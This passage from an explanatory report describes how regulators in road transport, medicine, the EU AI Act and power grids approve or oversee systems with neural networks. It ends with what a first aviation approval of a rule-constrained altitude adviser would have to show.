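Binding rules apply mainly to the vehicle's behaviour. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention. The system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and it must keep a minimum distance from the car ahead, which at 60 km/h is 1.6 seconds of travel, or 26.7 metres. But if another car cuts in, the system may restore the distance at the next opportunity without braking harshly. A monitor that enforced the minimum distance at every moment would therefore be stricter than the law and might cause an accident.

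Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this regulation in December 2021. Such cars commonly use neural networks for perception, so authorities have almost certainly approved vehicles that contain them. Those approvals are based on audits, track tests and road tests of the whole system, and they don't certify that a network obeys a logical rule. A broader UN regulation for automated driving, which was due for a vote in June 2026, also relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence.

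EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, comes closest to setting a numerical limit, suggesting an indicative one of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on existing accident data. Showing by testing alone that a vehicle meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death, by the same arithmetic as before. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and states such as California issue permits for driverless services.

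### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must have reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective for its intended use. It has authorised more than a thousand devices with AI functions, most of them for medical images. Many reached the market because their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, which can require much less evidence than a new clinical trial.

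The FDA required a clinical trial before it authorised IDx-DR in 2018. The system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides without a specialist whether the patient needs a referral. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report that it detected the disease in 173 of 198 patients who had more than a mild form, and correctly cleared 556 of 621 who did not. Before the trial, the researchers had set minimum rates of 85% for detection and 82.5% for clearance.

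Under a rule such as "refer every patient with more than mild disease", IDx-DR failed for about one in eight of the patients the rule covers. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a flight control system, but many of these patients might otherwise not have been examined. The FDA compares benefits with risks, so the failure rate it can tolerate depends partly on what care patients would get without the device.

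An accuracy target of this kind might not expose broken logical rules. For example, a trial that measured only five-year predictions would miss the contradictions between predictions for shorter and longer periods in the diabetes models described earlier. A developer who relies on such a rule for safety would have to include it in the device's requirements and test it separately.

Since 2022, American law has allowed manufacturers to seek the FDA's approval for future changes, such as retraining a network, by submitting a predetermined change control plan with their application. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what effects they could have. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance on these plans is not binding, but an authorised plan limits what the manufacturer may change. A similar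 plan for a network with logical rules could require a new proof, or a new test on fresh data, after every retraining.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding, but its technical duties are broad. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Providers should also make systems as resilient as possible to errors, and may use backups or fail-safe plans to do so. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that providers define in advance. This testing requirement favours claims about how often a system violates a rule, while the option of fail-safe plans leaves room for guaranteeing each output. The Act sets no acceptable violation rate and doesn't require proofs.

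An amendment postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Medical devices were in the second group when the EU adopted the Act.

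Most of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for these sectors. This obligation is the legal reason for NPA 2025-07, which EASA describes as a response to the part of the Act that contains Articles 9 and 15.

### Power grids

No public body appears to certify learned controllers for power grids, so operators largely decide for themselves whether to use one and remain responsible for the result. In the United States, mandatory reliability standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation require operators to keep the grid within its limits, whatever software they use. If they exceed one of the most critical limits, where a violation could start a cascade of failures, they have at most 30 minutes to correct it.

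Such a limit applies to the grid over time, so a learned controller could propose settings that briefly break it without putting the operator in breach, as long as the problem is corrected in time. A conventional power-flow calculation can check each proposal before the operator acts on it, so guaranteeing each output is the most natural approach. The upper bounds proven by Giraud and colleagues could help in choosing a neural network, but most are too high to replace this check.

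The EU's AI Act will add duties for learned components that protect the electricity supply. Providers can assess these systems under the Act's internal control procedure, without an outside certifier. A network that only searches for cheaper generator settings may not count as a safety component.

### What a first approval would have to show

A function like the cruise-altitude adviser would be a good candidate for the first approval involving a soft rule. Suppose the rule is "never recommend an altitude that the aircraft cannot reach at its current weight", and the developer trained the network with a logical penalty for breaking it. The developer would first have to explain which hazard the rule prevents and define the permitted weights, temperatures and other inputs. Because the network has few inputs, a verifier might prove the rule for all permitted values, with a margin for rounding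 errors. The developer would then have to show that the proof applies to the network as installed.

If the proof fails or takes too long, a few lines of conventional code could check each recommended altitude against the aircraft's limit and withhold any that exceed it. The developer could trace and test this code under DO-178C. Withholding a recommendation is safe here because the pilot can choose an altitude without the adviser. The developer could compare the network with one trained without the penalty to see whether the penalty made such rejections rarer.

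An aircraft can waste fuel at a recommended altitude even if it is able to reach it, so the application would also need an error rate measured on independent flights that represent the operating conditions. After approval, the airline would have to record rejected recommendations and watch for changes in how often they occur.

Such an approval would set a useful precedent for other advisory functions with few inputs. A network that detects runways in camera images would need much more, including evidence that it recognises real runways in every kind of weather and light it may operate in. At level B, its developer would also have to support a claim of at most one hazardous failure in 10 million flight hours, and regulators have not yet agreed on what evidence would be enough for a neural network.
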